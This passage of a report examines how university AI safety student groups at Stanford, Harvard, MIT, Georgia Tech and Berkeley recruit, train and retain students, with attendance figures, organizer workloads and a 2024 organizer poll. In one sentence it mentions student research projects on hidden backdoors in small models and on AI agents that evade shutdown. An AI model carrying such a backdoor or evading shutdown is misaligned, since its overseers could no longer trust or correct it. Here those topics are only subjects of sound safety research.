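The argument depends most on the third premise. If students had heard of AI safety but preferred a better-paid job or found the arguments weak, more publicity would recruit few of them. In 2022 it was reasonable to think most had not heard of it. An organizer in Georgia Tech's EA group, who made much the same case that year, knew of only 16 university groups anywhere with significant AI safety activities, compared with more than 80 EA groups. The premise is less plausible in 2026, when AI risk is often in the news.

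Georgia Tech's spring 2022 course also provided some early evidence for the fourth premise, since about 30 of the 33 people on it had never been involved with the EA group that ran it. But that group had started only the previous August, so few students had been able to get involved.

The first premise now needs qualifying. SPAR has far more applicants than places, so there is no general shortage of people who want to start. There may instead be a shortage of people who can already do the work or supervise it. A student group can still help with that, but only if it does more than introduce people to the subject.

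### The four stages of the Stanford plan

Mukobi divided the plan into four stages: a talent pool, a funnel, a pipeline and a network.

Organizers would recruit from more or less the whole student body. They would email university-wide lists, ask professors for a few minutes at the start of class, and contact clubs for AI, policy and entrepreneurship. They would invite everyone to an hour-long session with free food and books, early enough in the term that students still had free evenings. The session would consist of a live or recorded talk of about 20 minutes, a group discussion, and an appeal for people with many kinds of skills. Students would only have to leave a name and email address to sign up for the reading course.

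The reading course was the funnel. Most students would take the technical version of AGI Safety Fundamentals, and those better suited to policy would take the governance version. Students who had already read a lot could skip the course. Mukobi expected many people to find out that they did not want to work in AI safety, and he didn't mind losing them, but he wanted to keep good students who might leave because they were busy, bored or felt out of place. So he planned to group people with similar backgrounds, send reminders a day or two before each meeting, and have everyone write a question about the readings in a shared spreadsheet, where the others could see who had not written one.

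Students who finished the course, stayed interested and seemed promising to the organizers would become core members. The group would try to keep nearly all of them and get each one a job in the field. Core members would have regular one-to-one meetings and a weekly session where they shared their goals and worked side by side. The organizers would suggest useful university classes and form study groups around them. Mukobi also hoped members would do useful work before graduating, such as running experiments or writing up policy research.

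The network was the least developed stage. Former members and professionals would mentor students, speak at events and pass on job openings. In their first year, groups had no former members, so they relied on people the organizers already knew.

Harvard's organizers began with a much smaller group. They wrote individually to people they knew were interested in AI safety, followed up with each of them, and admitted those who were considering a career in it. Nearly everyone they wrote to joined, and after three months the group had more than 15 active members. Harvard's approach was still similar to Stanford's in some ways, because earlier outreach had helped to find the people invited. Harvard students had already spent a semester giving away books about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster), running reading groups and holding weekly dinners.

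Even so, the Harvard and MIT groups kept aiming for a narrower audience than Mukobi intended. According to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022), organizers there looked for the most promising students with technical backgrounds through networks of friends and the mailing lists of advanced computer science and mathematics classes. From the beginning, organizers agreed on the reading course but differed on how many people to invite to it.

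### How many students an organizer can support

Mukobi made what he called a "very rough calculation" of the work involved, assuming that each organizer had ten hours a week.

| Weekly task | Hours | Students supported |
|---|---|---|
| Two reading groups of eight | 4 | 16 fellows |
| Five half-hour one-to-one meetings | 2.5 | 5 core members |
| One event | 3.5 | Open to several kinds of student |
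| Total | 10 | 16 fellows and 5 core members |

Four organizers could therefore support 64 fellows and 20 core members. They would also run four events a week, which is probably more than the group needs. Running only one between them would save ten and a half hours, enough for 21 more one-to-one meetings or five more reading groups. Meeting each core member every two weeks instead of every week would double the number of core members again.

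However, the calculation leaves out much of the work, including publicity, reading applications, booking rooms and keeping accounts. Mukobi thought most of the critical work came before the term started, but some of these jobs continue all year. He also said he probably wouldn't recommend the plan to a newer community without either an established EA group or at least four part-time organizers. Many of the groups that started later had neither, and two founders who try to copy every part of the plan will soon run out of time.

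His figures describe how many people organizers have time for, not how many fellows will become core members. Later experience at Georgia Tech suggests that few will. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* (2025) estimates the proportion at under 20%. At that rate, 64 fellows would produce at most 12 new core members. A group could still reach 20 within two terms if most of them stayed, so his calculation is plausible, but growth would be slower than it first appears.

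The Georgia Tech organizers also estimated that more than 90% of their active members and organizers had once been fellows. They described the course as "high recall and low precision", meaning that it takes in nearly everyone who later becomes active, along with many people who don't. This is roughly what Mukobi wanted from a funnel. But neither percentage includes students who never came near the group, so the figures cannot show how many suitable students never applied.

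### Objections to the plan

One objection was that AI safety needs a few exceptional people more than it needs many good ones. In some kinds of research, a few people produce most of the important results. If that is true of AI safety, 64 fairly able students may be worth less than one outstanding student.

Mukobi replied that a wide search is a good way to find the outstanding student. When ability varies this much, the best person in a large sample will usually be much better than the best in a small one. He also thought that governance, operations and security depended less on a few people, and that the field might have room for many more workers by the time new undergraduates graduated.

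The reply is a good defense of wide advertising, but it doesn't show that organizers should divide their time evenly among the people who turn up. It also depends, as Mukobi recognized, on whether exceptional students would find AI safety without the group. The *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* (2026) recommends that organizers give most of their attention to a few highly motivated people. It also reports that nearly all the members who completed competitive research programs, or who seemed likely to stay in the field, had shown an interest in AI safety early on. This supports concentrating on a few people, but it also suggests that the group may have made less difference, because students who are interested from the start are the most likely to have entered the field without it.

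Another objection was that outreach might speed up AI development, because some recruits would go on to build more powerful systems. Mukobi planned to offer technical training only after the reading course, when organizers would have some idea of who cared about safety, and to discuss the risks of particular jobs in one-to-one meetings. These steps would probably keep some people out of that work. But students who want training and contacts have a good reason to say they care about safety, and others may sincerely change their minds when a company offers them a job.

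He argued that the plan would be worthwhile even if it sent as many people into making AI more capable as into safety. Many people already work on capabilities, he wrote, and only a small part of that work brings powerful AI closer. Safety is a small field where a newcomer can still find easy, useful projects. He concluded that an extra safety researcher should do more good than an extra capabilities researcher does harm.

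The conclusion depends on the ratio of members who go into capabilities to those who go into safety. If a group sends five people into capabilities for each one it sends into safety, the safety researcher has to do more than five times as much good as each capabilities researcher does harm for the group to do more good than harm. A fair count would leave out students who would have joined an AI company anyway, and at Stanford that could be many of them. No group seems to know its own ratio. Georgia Tech's retrospective, for example, lists the safety programs and organizations that members joined but has no figure for those who went into capabilities.

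Another difficulty, raised by a reader of the Stanford plan, is that organizers are often the students closest to doing useful research themselves. If they spend ten hours a week on dinners and reading groups, they have less time to learn how to do it. The reply was that leading a discussion or a research project also teaches the organizer, and that some people would rather organize than do research. This seems right for leading discussions, but less so for arranging dinners. It helps if a group has enough organizers to let a strong researcher step back, as MIT's EA group did in spring 2022.

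### The 2024 poll

*AI Safety University Organizing* (2024) began with a meeting in June of 13 current and prospective organizers from nine universities. They considered writing a joint guide but worried that people would repeat one another's guesses, so they asked organizers at 11 universities for two-page retrospectives on their own experience, and seven replied. Each retrospective was to cover the group's purpose, structure, advertising and activities, including those that had failed.

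The main points of these documents became 21 claims about running a group. In August, about 15 organizers at OASIS 3.0, a later round of the organizers' workshop, voted on the claims, said which ones they wanted to discuss, and then discussed eight. The table below lists the 16 claims with a full numerical count, in shortened wording.

| Claim | For | Against | Wanted to discuss it |
|---|---|---|---|
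| Participants should do the readings in the session | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Groups should not change the AI Safety Fundamentals syllabus too much | 6.5 | 6 | 5 |
| Even introductory fellowships should have hands-on content | 2.5 | 7 | 5 |
| A shorter introduction should come before or replace the fellowship | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Introductory fellowships should be selective, for example accepting under 50% | 9 | 2 | 5 |
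| Groups should select for talent over motivation | 3 | 9 | All |
| Advertising should explicitly mention catastrophic risk | 9 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Outreach should be as truthful as possible, including being somewhat "doomy" | 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| It is fine to co-host socials or coworking with the EA group | 3.5 | 9 | 7 |
| Groups should try to work with an AI ethics club if there is one | 8 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Most groups do too little outreach to faculty | 8 | 3 | 7 |
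| Research projects are generally good after the introduction | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Machine-learning bootcamps demand too much of students to be worth running | 3.5 | 5 | 4 |
| Bootcamps should be a few long sessions, not short weekly ones | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Talks and panels help recruit fellows at the start of term | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Talks and panels motivate existing members | 6.5 | 1 | 3 |

Everyone agreed with four other claims: that good talks improve a group's image on campus, and that groups should work with the university's AI club, hold socials every week or two, and be selective about membership, including by removing inactive members. The count for the remaining claim, about letting members propose papers for a reading group, is incomplete.

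These are small numbers. No claim in the table received more than 12.5 votes, so some of the 15 organizers must have abstained each time. The unexplained half votes presumably came from people who were undecided. If 11 organizers were drawn at random from an evenly divided population, they would split at least as unevenly as 9 to 2 about one time in 15. The organizers at OASIS were also not a random sample. They ran groups that still existed and could send someone to a workshop, so the poll missed clubs that had used the same methods and folded.

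The larger problem is that the votes recorded only the organizers' opinions. Finding out whether a practice works requires comparing results with and without it. Mukobi had proposed judging a group mainly by how many students it caused to take up useful careers in AI safety, but none of the votes came with data on that. Agreement between organizers is also weaker evidence than independent agreement would be, because many of them used the same syllabus and advice. *AI Safety University Organizing* describes its own advice as "rough early guesses".

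### Reading in the session

In Mukobi's plan, students would do the reading at home, and the reminders and spreadsheet were meant to make sure they did. Harvard's first organizers assigned no homework. At their two-hour Monday meetings, students read printed papers in silence for about an hour, then discussed them over dinner. In the 2024 poll, most voters preferred the Harvard method, and nobody discussed it.

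They reasoned that students often skip reading at home and remember a text better if they have just read it. A facilitator can also count on everyone having read the same material. Organizers recommended paper copies, partly because students with open laptops may start doing something else.

Many groups, perhaps most, still assigned reading in advance at the time of the vote. One reason may be that a syllabus with two hours of weekly preparation won't fit into a 90-minute meeting, so organizers who move the reading into the session have to shorten it or lengthen the meetings. Georgia Tech's organizers were considering longer meetings in 2026, after many of their fellows had stopped doing the reading. MIT's fall 2026 course already has no homework.

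The problem varies between groups. An organizer at the University of Buenos Aires, commenting on *AI Safety University Organizing*, reported that most participants there read the material beforehand, but almost none did the exercises. The group split up at the start of each session so that those who had done the work could discuss open questions while the rest heard a short summary. Splitting the group keeps the discussion at a higher level, but students who don't prepare may never get to join it.

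### Choosing participants

The plan at Stanford was to let students join the reading course by leaving an email address. The organizers polled in 2024 wanted an application that took at least 15 minutes, even if the group was going to accept everyone, because it would deter people who were likely to drop out. Most also favored accepting fewer than half of applicants. In the discussion, they added that a group needed enough applicants first, and that it should accept whoever met a set standard rather than aim for a particular percentage.

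The organizers polled were much less willing to choose talent over motivation. The poll's example was a highly motivated student with no background in computer science who applies for a technical course. A large majority opposed a rule against admitting such students, although some groups did require an earlier class in machine learning. All of the voters wanted to discuss this question.

Georgia Tech's figures for 2025–26 show how much selectivity can depend on the number of applicants. In the fall, the group accepted about 58 of 150 applicants for its technical course, or 39%. In the spring, it accepted 68 of 88, or 77%. The retrospective describes selection as "noisy" and says the group missed several great applicants in the fall because it did not have room for them. It advises running more fellowships if there are enough promising applicants.

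Much better attendance in fall than in spring would have been some evidence that careful selection works, but the published figures combine the two terms. Policy cohorts ended the course at 85% of their starting size and technical cohorts at 50%. The policy course was also more selective over the year, accepting about 36% of applicants compared with 53% for the technical course. We would expect this pattern if selection improved attendance, but the courses also differed in subject and in the kinds of student who took them, and either difference could explain the gap.

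Organizers may also have a biased view of selection, because they notice when someone they accepted stops attending after a few weeks but usually hear nothing more about a good applicant they rejected. After a few terms, an organizer will remember many people who were wrongly accepted and hardly any who were wrongly rejected, and will tend to think the group should have been stricter.

### What the posters say about risk

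The first groups were cautious about mentioning extinction. Harvard's organizers put plenty of research on their website but little general discussion of existential risk. The Georgia Tech organizer who made the case for student groups in 2022 suggested leaving "existential risk" and "artificial general intelligence" out of publicity so that a course would look more mainstream. Mukobi was more direct, writing in his draft invitation to students that advanced AI could be very good or very bad for the world, and that there was a lot of evidence it would be bad by default.

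In the 2024 poll, organizers voted 9 to 0.5 in favor of mentioning catastrophic risk explicitly, though they still thought a group could choose its own words, such as "risks from advanced AI". Being open is fairer to students, who can then decide whether to spend eight weeks on the topic. It probably also reduces the number who leave when they find out what the course is about.

The vote against "doomy" outreach is harder to interpret because the claim combined two things. A voter who disagreed might have wanted to keep some frightening truths off posters, or might only have disliked a gloomy tone. The eight organizers were probably not voting against telling the truth.

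A broader message can attract people whom a warning about catastrophe would not. The Buenos Aires group initially put little emphasis on catastrophic risk and presented its course as a look at how AI might change society. A physics professor came because she wanted to reduce bias in her research, found that AI safety covered much more than that, and became a regular. This is only one case, but it matters because groups have found academics particularly hard to recruit.

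### EA groups, other clubs and professors

Under the Stanford plan, the EA group would send over members who were interested in AI, and Mukobi suggested that it could also take on some of the organizing work. In the 2024 poll, most voters did not want to share even socials or coworking sessions with EA groups. They worried that people interested in AI safety would stay away because of EA, that EA members would stay away because of AI safety, and that EA's reputation would affect their own.

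The organizers had no such objection to other clubs. Almost all supported working with AI ethics clubs, and all supported working with AI clubs, although they did not want a joint introductory course that would dilute their own subject. So the vote on regular shared events with EA groups reflects a concern about EA in particular. In the discussion, some organizers still saw benefits in contact between the two groups, especially where they shared organizers, and someone suggested occasional joint events as a compromise.

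Attitudes to professors changed in the opposite direction. Mukobi planned to wait until the group had a better reputation before approaching AI professors who did not share its concerns, except to ask for a few minutes in class. In 2024 organizers voted 8 to 3 that most groups were doing too little to reach faculty. A sympathetic professor can help a very small group. In Buenos Aires, one sent emails vouching for the course and attended most of the sessions.

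### After the introductory course

Organizers disagreed most about what to teach and what should come next. They split almost evenly on how closely to follow the AI Safety Fundamentals syllabus, though most thought it a good starting point. More favored than opposed beginning with something shorter than a fellowship, to spend less effort on people who would soon leave. Yet in discussion they put the best length for an introductory program at around seven weeks, close to the usual length, though they marked this as uncertain.

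The list of takeaways in *AI Safety University Organizing* is easy to misread because some headings state the view that got fewer votes. One heading states that including hands-on content in introductory programs "is beneficial", followed by the label "Uncertain", although voters had rejected a similar claim by 7 to 2.5. The headings on choosing talent over motivation and on whether advanced bootcamps suit student groups also state the minority view.

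Most likely, these headings repeat the claims organizers discussed, and the label means they did not settle the question. The poll's claim was also worded differently. It was that even introductory courses *should* have hands-on content, and an organizer could think coding exercises beneficial without wanting every group to include them. Still, someone who read only the headings would misunderstand what most organizers thought. The main worry about exercises was that students didn't finish those assigned as homework.

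Research projects won a narrow majority, even though groups that had run their own reported mixed results at best. Beginners need supervision, and an undergraduate club may not have anyone who can provide it. Many organizers therefore preferred to send members to outside programs such as SPAR and keep their own time for activities that had to happen on campus.

Bootcamps have a similar difficulty. Georgia Tech tried a lighter version, in which students worked through the materials of ARENA, a demanding course in AI safety engineering, and could ask for a mentor. Eight people took part in the first months, and most of them planned to go into AI safety research full-time. By mid-2026 about 40 people had taken part but only two still worked with the group, which replaced the program with workshops of two or three hours. Some of the others may have learned a lot and gone elsewhere, but the organizers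 concluded that students need more contact than they had been given to get through such a demanding curriculum. The voters at OASIS had leaned the same way, preferring a few long sessions to short weekly ones.

Some organizers have since moved further from the idea of training large numbers of undergraduates. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, written after the next OASIS workshop, is for organizers who expect very powerful AI within a few years. It recommends prioritizing graduate students and skilled researchers who could make a difference within two or three years, and offering them selective training and small gatherings. Mukobi had been thinking about what the field would need in four years, when a new undergraduate would graduate. If there is less time than that, a group's effort is much better spent on a doctoral student who already knows machine learning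 than on a first-year student with no experience. However, the organizers polled in 2024 were "very confident" that graduate students were hard to attract. Their best suggestion was to ask these students to lead something, such as a reading group or a research team.

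## Harvard and MIT: two groups with an office and a parent organization

At the start of fall 2022, about 15 students from Harvard and MIT met once a week to read papers on AI alignment. By early December they had become two groups, the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) and MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), with 13 sections of an introductory course, an office near Harvard and a research program. The organizers described the term in *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, which is more useful than most such accounts because it gives figures and lists their own mistakes.

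### The fall 2022 fellowship

The introductory technical fellowship took up most of the organizers' time. They received over 230 applications and enrolled about 130 people. About 60 of those enrolled (46%) were still attending in early December, so the average section had shrunk from ten people to fewer than five. The course had not quite finished, so even fewer may have completed it. Losing half the class is not unusual, and Georgia Tech's technical course had similar attrition.

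The organizers had planned a smaller course and meant to spend more of the term on machine learning skills and student research, but they changed their plans when they got more strong applicants than expected. They still paired 20 students with research mentors, on six to ten projects by one organizer's guess. The mentoring only started in late October, and most of the students did little research before the term ended.

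They also lengthened AGI Safety Fundamentals, then seven meetings of an hour and a half, to ten meetings of two hours so that students could do all the reading in the room. If a reading didn't work well in the sections that met early in the week, the organizers tried to find a clearer one before the later sections met. Sometimes they gave different sections different readings to see which worked better.

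### What the organizers credited

The organizers thought their recruiting had worked because they presented alignment as an interesting technical problem that was also extremely important. They advertised to advanced classes and asked well-connected students to message their friends.

They had no comparison group that heard a more altruistic pitch, so it is hard to say how much the wording mattered. The applications cannot have come from the surge of interest that followed ChatGPT's release, because OpenAI released it at the end of November 2022, after the course had filled.

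However, *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team* (2022) credited "a big portion" of the group's early success to a semester of outreach about existential risk. The two accounts are compatible, because this outreach had found a core of members that the technical pitch could build on. A new group that copied only the pitch would lack that core.

One of the organizers told a student who had just helped start a group at USC that the pitch also attracted people who were excited about AI but not very interested in safety. The organizer suggested opening a course with several weeks on safety so that these people would leave before the technical material. But the *Update* also proposed moving technical material earlier. Many participants' favorite readings were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system, and came in weeks seven and eight, after many people had dropped out.

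These aims conflict, because earlier technical material may keep some of the people the group would rather lose. The organizer did not think this very dangerous, since little of the course's technical content would help anyone build more powerful AI. The change also might not have kept many students, since the people who named interpretability as their favorite topic had already stayed long enough to read about it.

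All but one of the reading group facilitators had done research on their group's topic, and most were doctoral students. The organizers believed this improved the discussions and made the groups look more professional. But few ordinary members were qualified to facilitate, and most full members were too busy for the research program, so the main activities left for them were a weekly meeting and the retreats. The organizers listed this lack of activities for experienced members as one of their mistakes.

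More than a dozen organizers at Harvard and MIT each worked over ten hours a week on the groups, and several worked mostly full-time, for a total of well over 120 hours a week. Mukobi allowed 40 hours for 64 fellows in the calculation for Stanford. The Harvard and MIT organizers spent at least three times as many hours for about twice as many fellows, although some of that time went into opening the office and running two retreats for 85 people.

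### Why MIT lost more students

The organizers said the dropout rate was significantly higher at MIT, but they did not publish separate figures for each campus, so the size of the gap is unclear.

They suggested four possible reasons: MIT had no office, its course started later, fewer students joined with friends, and MIT students might dislike reading groups. The campuses differed in all four ways, and with only two campuses there is no way to tell which difference mattered. The office is the most obvious candidate, because almost all of Harvard's meetings took place there, with food and other members nearby, while MAIA's were spread across classrooms.

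The organizers left a fifth difference off their list: HAIST had already met for a semester, while MAIA was new. HAIST therefore began the fall with members who knew one another and a leader who had practiced running meetings. That alone might explain much of the stronger community at Harvard, and perhaps some of the friend groups too.

A late start doesn't easily explain MIT's higher losses, since students who began later would have had fewer weeks in which to drop out by December. It could still have contributed if students had already filled their evenings with other things. The supposed dislike of reading groups now looks doubtful, since MAIA still uses one as its main way of bringing people in. MAIA has also kept its sections at the size that one reader of the *Update* had suspected was too large.

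The comparison is more useful for judging what the two campuses had in common. Both used the same adapted syllabus, and nearly all the facilitators had research experience. Even if these helped, they were not enough to keep students coming at MIT.

MAIA's later history could have provided a better test. Its organizers planned to open an office in February 2023, and Open Philanthropy paid $143,751 towards renting one. MAIA does not appear to have published attendance figures from before and after the move. Even a large improvement would have been hard to attribute to the office, because the organizers intended to fix the other three problems in the same semester. They could have learned far more by holding some MIT sections in the new office and others in classrooms.

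### The parent organization and the new name at Harvard

The groups are older than their parent organization, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI). CBAI was announced in December 2022 as a new nonprofit that would support students in the area who wanted careers in AI safety. Its four founders included Davies, who had started HAIST, and Trevor Levin and Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who had organized the fall retreats.

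CBAI is the groups' fiscal sponsor and helps with administration. It has since taken on much more, so the student groups are now a smaller part of its work. *Apply Now CBAI Spring Research Fellowship in AI Safety* advertised a ten-week fellowship in Harvard Square in early 2026 for up to 15 people, each with an $8,000 stipend, housing and up to $10,000 of computing. The fellows share workspace and events with the two student groups, so undergraduates can have dinner with full-time safety researchers.

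Harvard's group changed its name during its second year. In March 2023 The Harvard Crimson called it HAIST, and by March 2024 Harvard Magazine was calling it the AI Safety Student Team (AISST). The group does not seem to have explained the change, and its web address still uses the old initials.

Its stated purpose had broadened too. The 2022 announcement was about encouraging undergraduates to take up technical careers. AI Safety Student Team's *Our Mission* now describes a community of "technical and policy researchers", and the Berkman Klein Center (2025), a Harvard center that studies the internet and society, also mentions law students. The broadening probably began before the name change, because the Harvard and MIT organizers were already running governance courses in fall 2022. The Berkman Klein Center also held a joint series of talks with AISST in spring 2025, so by then the group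 had at least one partner inside the university.

### Size, workshops and bootcamps

In March 2023 the Crimson reported that the Harvard group, AISST, had 35 members from Harvard and MIT and about 50 students in its fellowship. AISST says it has received over a hundred applications a semester for its technical course and accepted around half, which would also give about 50 fellows. AISST's statement may be several years old, so it is weak evidence about 2026.

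MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) claims more than 300 active members, nearly nine times the Harvard group's membership in 2023, and over 1,300 people in its Slack chat workspace. The two membership figures are not directly comparable, because Harvard at first admitted only people who were considering a career in alignment, while MAIA does not define "active". The Slack total is an even looser measure, since people often join a workspace and never open it again.

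In a 2026 job advertisement, *Workshops and Events Lead*, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) reported five joint weekend workshops per academic year, each with about 40 participants and ten guests. That makes about 200 participant places a year, though one student can attend several times. CBAI wanted to increase the number of workshops to eight, which would provide about 320 places.

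After the 2022 retreats, several participants said they were much more likely to pursue alignment or a related field. People often feel that way at the end of a good retreat, and the organizers did not report whether the feeling lasted. *Are we cooked?* (edwardf8, 2026) is a more detailed account by a Carnegie Mellon student who wrote down their views before and after the March 2026 workshop.

At one session, a speaker from Anthropic asked the audience to estimate the probability of a catastrophe killing over a billion people under various scenarios. In many of the talks, speakers suggested that AI might automate research within two or three years. The student had arrived "very anti-company" and left seeing real reasons to work at a leading AI developer. They met some pushback against going into academia but still planned to do so, and they still favored strong regulation.

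Although this is one person's blog post, it shows an influence that a count of careers in "AI safety" would miss. The weekend didn't change the student's career plan, but it made AI companies seem a more acceptable place to work. That will please people who think safety researchers do the most good inside those companies, but not people who worry about student groups supplying the companies with staff.

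The first bootcamp, planned for January 2023, was meant for students who cared about safety but had little experience of machine learning. Its successor, CAMBRIA, follows the ARENA course and requires only some Python and basic linear algebra. MAIA still lists CAMBRIA among its programs, but it now serves people far beyond Harvard and MIT. *CAMBRIA's 1st edition*, by a participant from Argentina, reports that 20 people attended for three weeks, including one from Australia and another from Vietnam.

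### Whose research is it?

MAIA counts 43 papers by its members and alumni. *AISST's 2024 Summer in Research* lists over 24 papers and policy works that the Harvard group had released since June 2024. Members did most of this work outside the clubs. MIT AI Alignment's *Research* states that they did it in their own research groups and institutions.

Harvard's list includes three papers about machine learning for MRI scans and five by Samuel Marks, who had organized the 2022 fellowship and by then worked at Anthropic. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, about how much access to an AI system an outside auditor needs, appears on both groups' lists, so adding the two totals would count it twice.

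The lists show that productive researchers belong to these groups, but not how many of the papers would exist without the groups. AISST acknowledges that many members arrive "equipped to contribute". A survey by AISST's director and deputy director is more clearly the group's own work. Of the 326 Harvard undergraduates who took part, 40% agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

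### What a smaller group could copy

Some of the most useful habits at Harvard cost almost nothing. In the group's first semester, its founder messaged most members before most meetings, especially those who might not otherwise come, and asked people to tell him if they would be away. The announcement advised other groups to admit only people who took the subject seriously, even if that meant starting with about five. It added that the meetings probably would not have worked if the leaders and a few members had not already known the basics. A founder can learn those by taking an introductory course first.

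Replacing confusing readings is also free, as is asking a few mathematics students to invite their friends. A club that can't afford an office can still book the same room every week and bring food. That would have solved part of MAIA's problem in 2022, though members would still have had nowhere to work together between meetings.

Experienced facilitators are harder to find. Boston has an unusually large number of doctoral students who work on AI, and most universities don't have enough to staff 13 sections. A group with one experienced facilitator can run one good section. The organizers thought it was important to get one or two programs working well before adding more.

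The organizer who replied to the USC student advised groups without mentors to teach machine learning skills instead of running research projects. The organizer argued that beginners learn little from projects they invent alone, and that a frustrating project can put them off the field. Skills training, the organizer thought, would be nearly as valuable and much easier to do well. Georgia Tech's later experience casts doubt on whether it is easier, since few of the people who tried its self-directed version of ARENA stayed with the group. The same organizer thought an hour a week from an experienced mentor would be plenty for a project, and a small group may find that easier to arrange than staffing a bootcamp.

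Other student groups can also send members to the Harvard and MIT workshops. CAIAC members attended one in April 2025 and met students from Georgia Tech and Boston University. They heard researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. CAIAC did not have to find the speakers or the venue, a house in the woods.

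## Stanford and Berkeley: two groups near the AI industry

Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA) and the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS) both started in 2022, within about an hour's drive of OpenAI, Anthropic and many AI safety nonprofits. This gave them far more potential mentors than most student groups have. Berkeley's students used that advantage to build SPAR, the remote research program that Kairos now runs. Stanford's group became the main example in a critical Washington Post article about AI safety on campus.

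### Stanford's first year

Before the split in spring 2022, Stanford's EA group had already held one and a half alignment retreats, by its organizers' count, and spent a weekend on ELK, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. Two reasons for starting a separate group were that some newcomers avoided EA and some members felt crowded out. Mukobi also described a more practical reason. Some members had read enough to think AI was the most pressing problem but did not feel they had the skills or opportunities to work on it, and more dinners with speakers would not have helped them much.

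At first the organizers only meant to move their AI events into a group with a different name, but Mukobi wanted something much larger. He later acknowledged that the group had departed from parts of his published plan, but he did not list the changes. The Washington Post's July 2023 article, reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News, and his own later descriptions show some of them.

The reading course became a student-led seminar that counted for course credit. This was probably sensible, because students are less likely to abandon a course that appears on their transcript. The information session shrank from an hour to 30 minutes and included free boba tea. By July 2023, 100 students had completed the introductory or intermediate discussions.

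SAIA also offered more research than the plan had described. *Empowering AI Governance*, Mukobi's 2023 request for help paying for his master's degree, lists a supervised research program, hackathons, a research symposium and a retreat with other universities. He may have taken some of these ideas from Harvard and MIT. After reading an account of fall 2022 by the organizers there, he told them that Stanford would try to replicate some of their success, though he wondered whether their reading groups and retreats were too big.

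He said SAIA had over 100 "active core members", about five times as many as his plan had allowed for with four organizers. If only about 100 students had completed the discussions, either nearly all of them became core members or many core members skipped the course. Georgia Tech's organizers kept a much smaller share of their fellows, so Stanford's group had probably started using "core member" more loosely.

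The group operated under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which supports student research on threats to human survival. Mukobi had hoped that the new group would benefit from the reputation of a parent organization inside the university. Stanford EA's *Meet the Team* credits Kuhan Jeyapragasan and other student members with founding SERI. Jeyapragasan later set up AI safety programs at Harvard and MIT.

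### What SAIA does now

SAIA's recent work is much harder to establish. In June 2026, the group's listing on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, showed no upcoming events and carried the same mission statement, word for word, that Mukobi had used in 2023. An empty calendar at the end of the academic year means little, and the group may advertise elsewhere. Chin and Rodskog did not include Stanford among their 36 priority universities that summer, which would be strange if Stanford had no group. SAIA probably still exists, but it does not appear to have published a schedule, membership figure or list of projects for 2025–26.

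Students at Stanford can now learn about AI safety in ordinary classes. Stanford University (2025) scheduled a fall course with lectures, quizzes and a final project, covering subjects such as how developers encode human preferences in AI systems. Another course, *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence*, is for a technical audience and covers how to make an AI much smarter than people act as its operator intends. A student-led seminar filled an obvious gap in 2022, but the availability of courses like these gives SAIA more reason to shift its time from teaching the basics to mentoring and research.

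### Courses and projects at Berkeley

BASIS began its reading group in fall 2022. A directory page calls it the Berkeley AI Safety Student Initiative, so anyone counting groups from several lists could easily count it twice. Both names refer to a group with a research program and a DeCal, Berkeley's term for a student-taught course for university credit.

The group continued its research projects after SPAR moved beyond Berkeley. BASIS's *Fall 2024 Projects* (2024) announced five projects, most of which required at least eight to ten hours a week. Organizers screened the applications and sent each student's application to at most two mentors, who chose their own teams and could ask for an interview.

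BASIS has also expanded into policy, adapting the Harvard group's syllabus and adding its own material for a fall 2025 policy fellowship. The early readings explain the difference between AI safety and AI security, and one week's preparation includes the first twelve and a half minutes of a video on neural networks. A policy student could therefore start without having taken a computer science class.

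Open Philanthropy supported BASIS with a $227,000 grant to the university, according to Good Ventures, the foundation that funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. That is about a tenth of what Good Ventures gave the parent organization of the Harvard and MIT groups.

### How SPAR began

Stanford's SAIA had a "Supervised Program in Alignment Research". In spring 2023, BASIS borrowed the name, almost unchanged, and many of the materials for its own program, SPAR. BASIS also drew on a similar program at Oxford. The main difference was that people from outside Berkeley could join SPAR.

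The organizers explained their reasons in *Supervised Program for Alignment Research* (2023). Other groups had tried to run research projects but lacked supervisors and time to organize the work. A shared program would let many universities use the same administrators and mentors. The organizers thought a graduate student with a good project idea could guide a team of undergraduates, so mentors did not have to be famous.

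They contacted researchers in the Bay Area a few weeks before the semester, and 12 submitted proposals. One organizer had expected three to five projects. Students had about a week to apply.

| Applicants | Applied | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley students | 34 | 17 | 50% |
| Everyone else | 62 | 21 | 34% |
| Total | 96 | 38 | 40% |

Mentors saw the Berkeley students' applications first, so their higher acceptance rate does not show that they were better applicants. BASIS planned to give everyone the same deadline in the next round.

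Participants who knew little about AI safety had to take the group's DeCal at the same time. One project was about detecting hidden backdoors in small models, which make a model behave differently when it receives a particular trigger. Another was about AI agents that evade shutdown. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic supervised open-source software projects meant to teach students research engineering skills.

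The organizers acknowledged that they had started planning only about a month before the semester and that one person did most of the work. They also had no funding, so they could not immediately repay students for the computing power they used. Once the projects were running, the mentors needed little help from BASIS, so the organizers had trouble noticing when a project was going off track.

Their larger aim was to produce researchers who would not otherwise have entered the field. The first round provides little evidence on whether they did. Most projects required strong machine learning experience, and successful applicants tended to have done research already, so many of them might have found a project elsewhere.

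Stanford's students provided the original model for SPAR, and Berkeley's group, BASIS, ran the first SPAR round open to outsiders. For the fall 2023 round, BASIS worked with the groups at Stanford and Georgia Tech to expand SPAR to many universities. Kairos's latest round drew more than 60 times as many applications as BASIS's first.

### Professors and research organizations nearby

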